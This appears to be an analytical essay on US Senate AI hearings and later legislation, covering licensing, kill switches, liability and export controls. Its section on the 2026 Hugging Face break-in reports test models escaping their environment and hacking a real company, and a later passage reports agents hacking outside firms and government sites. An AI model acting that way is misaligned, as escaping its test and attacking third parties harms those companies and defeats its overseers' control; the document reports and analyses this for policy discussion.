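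Russell thought language models were worse, because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn to imitate what people write, and people write to persuade, sell or seduce, so a model may pick up those goals too. He pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a New York Times journalist at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The episode fits his theory, but a system that was merely continuing a story could have produced the same messages.

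He supported licensing and a new agency, and added four rules of his own:

- People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being, above all where nuclear weapons are involved.
- Every system should have a kill switch, which the provider must use if the system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
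- The government should force companies to withdraw any system that breaks the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

The recall rule would have taken ChatGPT off the market because, according to Russell's testimony, it had falsely accused an American professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of bribery. ChatGPT could have returned only once OpenAI showed that it would never do such a thing again. Russell accepted this. If a provider cannot show that its product is safe, he wrote, "so be it". He told the senators that no agency could match the sums investors were putting into AI, but that the threat of a recall would push companies to spend some of that money on safety.

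### Safety, innovation and proof

Russell told the senators that there was no real trade-off between safety and innovation, because an AI system that harms people is not good AI. That is true, but mostly by definition. A company with a useful and slightly dangerous product still has to choose between selling it now and spending two years fixing it. Amodei was more candid in his written testimony, warning that rigorous tests might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

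Russell's best example was nuclear power. He said regulators once accepted designs that might have a major core accident every 10,000 years, and the standard was now one every 10 million years. This shows that strict rules can produce better engineering, but few people would say American reactor building has innovated quickly. Some rules impose little burden. All three witnesses supported mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and Amodei did not think it would involve much of a trade-off.

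In the long run, Russell wanted provably safe AI, with a mathematical proof guaranteeing how it behaves. He acknowledged that nobody could yet write a criterion that would ban exactly the systems that threaten humanity, and that the theory he favoured was not nearly ready to serve as a required design. He compared existing safety training to nuclear technology that leaked constantly and often exploded.

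A more basic difficulty is that a proof only shows that a program meets a specification, so somebody first has to write down what "safe" means. If they get it wrong, as King Midas did with his wish, a program could be proved to meet the specification and still be unsafe. Proof seems much more feasible for narrow properties, such as whether a program can reach the internet. Russell's proposal for hardware was closer to this. Computers would refuse to run any software that did not carry a proof of safety or, at first, a signature from an authorised producer. He admitted that the change would require a huge effort from governments, industry and users. But only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so a government would at least know where to begin.

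In October 2025 Russell and Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Scientific consensus is a lower standard than proof and may be achievable.

### The kill switch and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models hacked the systems around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Russell had named such behavior as a trigger for the kill switch. The immediate damage was limited, but observers called the incident the first real case of loss of control.

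That description needs qualifying, because the test told the models to look for ways to break in, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so they did not start hacking unprompted. People also regained control. But nobody had asked the models to attack a real company. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI first treated the matter as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That is much closer to the story of King Midas than to Russell's theory that language models absorb human desires. It is also hard to reconcile with his view in 2023 that such models had difficulty devising complex plans.

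The incident also exposed a gap in Amodei's scheme. He had told Blumenthal that a model would probably pass its tests one day and then prove dangerous, so the government also needed a way to recall it. At Hugging Face, the harm came from the test itself, and mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill's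 text, Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, requires the action to be proportionate to the incident, so an order could stop short of a full shutdown. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records.

The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it applies only to systems offered to other parties and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack arguably left the test when it reached Hugging Face, but the model was still unreleased. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and a new model could hardly have earned that much. Russell's version had none of these limits and would have required the provider to act as soon as it detected the break-in, without waiting for an order.

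Even his version depends on someone noticing the problem, and a switch is of little use until people know which system to turn off. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Did the catastrophes crowd out present harms?

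A month before the July hearing, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It made the common complaint that talk of extinction flatters AI companies by making their products sound powerful, and takes attention away from people whom AI already harms.

Coverage of the hearing gave the critics some support. Reuters headlined its report *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, and *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the discussion of existential risk. But the senators spent much of the afternoon on other topics, including faked election videos, telephone scams and musicians' incomes. Russell suggested putting a big red frame around machine-made images, and Bengio wanted social media accounts restricted to people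 who had proved their identity. Hawley brought up workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour.

Each witness also had an answer to the complaint. Amodei said his proposed tests could cover bias, misinformation and child safety as well as weapons, and that work on nearer risks was good practice for distant ones. Bengio argued that the problems were related, since a face-recognition system that works badly on Black people is already failing to do what its makers intended. Russell put urgent regulation of current problems first among his proposals, ahead of basic safety requirements for AI.

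These answers work best where one remedy serves both purposes, as with Russell's recall rule, which covers defamation as well as weapons. They work less well for the Kenyan contractors, because safety tests on a finished model would not have raised anyone's pay. Amodei told Hawley that Anthropic used AI to do some of this kind of work and paid its contractors above California's minimum wage.

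## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the September witnesses

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework a few days before the third hearing. Blumenthal called it a blueprint for legislation, which he hoped to have by the end of 2023. He told the witnesses that the senators had "no pride of authorship" and would not be offended by criticism. In the text from Blumenthal's office, the senators ask Congress to do five things.

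| Part | What a company would have to do | What the text leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Register with an independent oversight body, accept its audits, and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting | How sophisticated a model has to be, which uses are high-risk, and what counts as passing a test |
| Legal accountability | Answer to the oversight body and to private lawsuits when its system breaches privacy, violates civil rights or causes other harm that a court would recognise | Whether a careful company is still liable, and how to divide the blame between a developer and a business that uses its model |
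| National security | Obey export controls and sanctions that keep advanced models, chips and related equipment from China, Russia, other adversaries and gross violators of human rights | Which chips and models, and whether renting out computing power or publishing a model online counts as a transfer |
| Transparency | Disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy, limits and safety, tell people when they are dealing with AI, mark deepfakes, and give independent researchers data | How much detail is enough, who counts as an independent researcher, and what happens to trade secrets |
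| Consumers and children | Fit "safety brakes" in high-risk uses, including notice of AI decisions and a right to human review, and give people control over their data | What the "strict limits" on generative AI for children would be, and up to what age |

The licence would have covered more than the one Altman proposed. He wanted to license future systems, but the senators gave GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example of a model whose developer should have to register. They also included models of any size for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, adopting Montgomery's idea that rules should depend on how AI is used.

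The framework's conditions were looser, though. A developer would have to maintain a testing programme, but the text does not require the model to pass the tests. It also does not mention revoking a licence, which was central to Altman's proposal, or recalling a product, which Marcus and Russell wanted. It is unclear whether a licence differs from registration, because the senators used both words for what seems to be the same step.

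Blumenthal said he could tie the framework's proposals to specific comments from earlier witnesses, which was true for much of the framework. Montgomery and Russell had wanted people to know when they are dealing with a machine. All three July witnesses had supported incident reporting, and Amodei had asked Congress to secure the supply of chips. The rules against conflicts of interest at the oversight body address the concern about regulatory capture that Marcus and Hawley raised in May. The private right of action and the exception to Section 230 came from Hawley himself.

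The July hearing otherwise had surprisingly little influence on the framework, which does not mention loss of control or biological weapons. It also does not propose a kill switch, research on countermeasures, or funding for the science of measurement, which Amodei had thought essential. Blumenthal overstated its attention to workers when he told the September witnesses that it "very much focuses on treatment of workers" and on training. Under the text, the oversight body would only monitor and report on effects such as those on employment.

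### Smith's licence and his circuit breaker

Brad Smith of Microsoft was the framework's warmest supporter. He called it a strong step in the right direction and mainly suggested that the senators say more about the benefits of AI, for instance in government services. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he thought licences were necessary but not sufficient for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses. He did not want an AI agency to take over approving every new drug from the FDA, so the FDA and every other regulator would have to learn to assess AI themselves.

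Ossoff asked Smith whether the company that trains a model, the one that sells it or the one that uses it would need the licence. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy, and compared it to aviation, where Boeing has to get a new aircraft certified before United Airlines can fly it. A developer would similarly have to get a future model certified before releasing it, and might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. Licensing deployment avoids a problem in Altman's version, which would have required a licence for development before anyone knew what the model could do.

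Smith was less sure about where to draw the line. He imagined an academic building a cheap open-source model that did only four things well, compared with GPT-4's 10,000, but one of those four could help create the next pandemic virus. A rule limited to the largest models would miss it, while a broader rule might also cover thousands of harmless projects. He called this a conundrum. Microsoft was trying to build safeguards into its data centres so that open models could run there without doing such harm, but these would not stop someone who ran a dangerous model elsewhere.

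The "safety brakes" in the framework are mostly notice and human review, which help people when a bank's software refuses them a loan. Smith used the term for a way to cut an AI system off, like the circuit breaker in a house. He thought a company should need one if it wants AI to control the electrical grid, the water supply or all the self-driving cars on the road. The idea is sensible and fairly cheap compared with a licence. But unlike a house, which is safe with the power off, a grid still needs somebody to run it once the AI has stopped. The brake would therefore have to include a tested way of operating without the AI and people who still know how to do it.

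Hawley was more interested in what Microsoft would do without a law. He asked Smith to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot, which they both believed was 13, and to verify users' ages properly. Smith would not commit. He said a 14-year-old might use an AI tutor to learn algebra, and that the company could fix faults within hours or days. Hawley replied that he did not want children to be "your guinea pig". Smith said he was not asking for trust, and that this was why there should be a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that there wasn't one. His criticism was fair, because Microsoft had so far given up nothing by supporting a future law and would have lost some users that week by raising the age.

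### Dally on chips and uncontrollable AI

William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, accepted that AI in high-risk sectors might need licences. He wanted the rules to depend on the consequences of a mistake, so a model choosing a medical procedure would face more rules than one setting a building's temperature. He did not think anyone could regulate who creates models. He said that the parameters of even a very large model fit on a big USB drive, and that people who could not train a model in the United States would train it somewhere else.

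He applied the same reasoning to chips, arguing that no country or company controlled a chokepoint because firms in Asia, Europe and elsewhere in America also made chips that could run AI. If foreign customers could not buy from NVIDIA, they would buy from another supplier, and software engineers would start writing for that supplier's chips. Those chips would eventually become the standard, and the United States would lose its lead without keeping AI chips from anyone.

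NVIDIA had an obvious interest in this argument, since export controls limit where it can sell. The argument about software is still serious, because a restriction can help create a competitor that makes the restriction useless. But Dally's claim that there was no chokepoint is too strong, since only a few factories make the most advanced chips, whoever designs them. A control can be worth having even if it only delays an adversary for some years. Blumenthal compared chip controls to nuclear export rules, under which the United States restricts certain technologies even though the rules do not always work.

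Smith openly disagreed with Dally, which company witnesses seldom do. He understood the argument that someone else would make the sale, but said a company or a country should be clear about how it wants others to use its technology, and that this principle was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". He suggested one set of controls for chips, cloud computing and models. Under this plan, a country that worried the US government might receive NVIDIA's chips only for a licensed data centre run by a trusted company that knew its customers. Microsoft would be well placed to be that company, so it could also gain business from the plan. The plan addresses the gap Blumenthal pointed out, that a foreign army could rent computing power it was not allowed to buy.

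The framework would also have applied export controls to AI models, an idea that looked rather theoretical in 2023. The Commerce Department imposed such controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Dally said that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is "science fiction, not reality". He argued that a model is a program that takes an input and produces an output, and that it cannot cause harm unless someone connects the output to something harmful. For critical applications, he recommended keeping a person between the output and whatever it would affect. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true.

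Dally's advice was good as a rule for engineers but wrong as a prediction. It relied on companies to keep people between AI systems and their actions, and companies have instead sold agents designed to act without someone approving each step. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI firms had disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models hacked outside companies and government websites. People did decide how much power to give those systems, as Dally said they always would, but they misjudged what the systems would do with it.

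### Hartzog's half measures

Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor, thought most AI policy up to then consisted of half measures. He defined a half measure as something necessary but not sufficient, which gives the illusion that lawmakers have done enough and leaves the business model alone. He gave three examples:

- Transparency does not produce accountability. People may understand perfectly well how a harmful system works and still have no power to stop it.
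- Reducing bias is hard because people do not agree on what fairness means. If a company did succeed, it might only have built a more effective tool for the powerful "to dominate, manipulate, and discriminate".
- Ethical principles are easy to adopt, but a company has no incentive to give up money for them.

He was nearly as doubtful about audits, assessments and certifications. He said companies turn them into box-checking exercises, which are too weak to counter the incentive of large profits.

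He wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI systems. Product liability law already lets people sue over a defective design, and consumer protection law can apply to a company that gives others the means to deceive. He also wanted companies to have duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, similar to those a doctor or lawyer owes a client, which they could not remove in their terms of service. A company with a duty of loyalty could not, for instance, use what a lonely customer tells its chatbot to sell him things that are bad for him. He also wanted Congress to ask whether some systems should exist at all, and to ban emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public places, predictive policing and social scoring.

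Before Hartzog spoke, Smith agreed with him that this was no time for half measures. Hirono, unimpressed, asked what a full measure would be for something anyone can use for anything, and Smith said that they would have to define it. Smith's agreement with Hartzog was limited, since he recommended certification, which Hartzog lists among the measures that do not work by themselves.

The framework's licensing and transparency parts are mostly procedures of the kind Hartzog distrusted, but it would also allow private lawsuits and directly ban sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-made child abuse material and election interference. Hartzog praised the senators for bringing many tools to the problem. He disagreed with them on facial recognition, which they wanted to license and he wanted to prohibit.

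### Would a perfect facial recognition system still be harmful?

Facial recognition is a good test of the argument because the best-known complaint about it is that it makes mistakes, and makes them more often with some groups than others. Suppose a city connects its street cameras to a system that identifies everyone equally well. The city publishes how the system works, and independent auditors confirm every claim.

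This would stop the police from arresting people because of a false match. But the city could also make a more reliable list of everyone who attended a protest or visited a particular clinic. Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and Iran's surveillance of women, and more accurate software would make neither more acceptable. An audit would not help either, since it would only confirm that the system did what the city wanted. Hartzog seems plainly right on this point.

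He went further than the example supports when he told Blackburn there was "no world" in which facial recognition and certain other biometric surveillance should be safe for anyone, and that Congress should prohibit them outright. A phone that checks its owner's face compares one person with one stored picture, at that person's request, and does not tell the government where anyone has been. His fallback, a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces, fits the harm much better. A defender of the police might instead propose requiring a warrant for each search. That would preserve some useful cases, such as finding a kidnapped child, but the cameras and the database would remain available to a later government with different rules.

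Hartzog's argument also works less well for other kinds of AI. When a chatbot harms someone by giving false medical advice, making it accurate removes the harm. The argument is strongest for systems that harm people by working as intended.

### From one page to several bills

The framework never became a bill of its own. Kennedy had said at the September hearing that Congress was not nearly ready to write a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose", and would more likely take baby steps. His prediction was more accurate than Blumenthal's. On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar, Hawley and two colleagues introduced a separate bill against deceptive AI content in elections. The clearest success is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced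 the GUARD Act in October 2025 to keep AI companions away from minors.

By then the Republicans had won the Senate, and Blackburn had taken over the subcommittee. Hawley kept holding AI hearings elsewhere. In September 2026 he held one on AI agents that hack, in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired that normally handles disasters, the District of Columbia and the census.

The nearest thing to a successor is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley introduced with Blumenthal in 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and estimate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", giving the government knowledge that the framework took for granted. Such incidents include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. Developers would have to take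 part in the testing before deploying an advanced system, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. But they would not need the department's approval, so a company could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and release the model anyway.

In September 2026 the two senators wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for a vote on it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they cited recent break-ins by AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly expressed fears about their own products. But the House was about to leave for six weeks, and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

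### The draft that would let Washington block a model

At the same time, Ted Cruz was helping to negotiate a stronger proposal. He had stopped Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023 and had invited Altman to condemn prior approval in 2025. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were discussing a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

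This comes close to a licence, except that the company could presumably go ahead unless the government objected, rather than having to wait for approval. The government would need to learn about a danger in time to object, so it matters a great deal who runs the tests, and the negotiators were fighting over that question. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. No text had appeared, and the extent of the government's power was still under discussion.

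The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas the 2023 framework had suggested letting state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. The override also worried the groups that most wanted a law. In a letter of 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further. The framework had proposed much of this three years earlier, but the groups now justified it by catastrophic and possibly existential risk, which the framework had never mentioned.

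Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of the month. Cruz said that the parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Meanwhile, the White House had AI executives sign a commitment to safety values, including internal controls and audits. The commitment, which Trump called "morally binding", is a clear example of Hartzog's third half measure.

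### Hawley returns to liability

Hawley had trusted courts more than agencies since the first hearing. On 29 September 2026, he announced a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company, or to a user who sends an agent to commit a crime. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill, although Roll Call still described it as upcoming that day.

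It is much narrower than the lawsuits proposed in the framework, which covered privacy, civil rights and any other harm that courts recognise. It may also be hard to use. To prove recklessness, a plaintiff normally has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. That is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, for which IBM had been willing to be held liable in 2023. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing the day after the announcement, preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage even if it was careful. He thought existing state law could already support many claims. He said criminal law was harder to apply because hacking statutes may require proof of intent and were written with people in mind.

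Within days, other members released their own versions of parts of the framework. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the first days of January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
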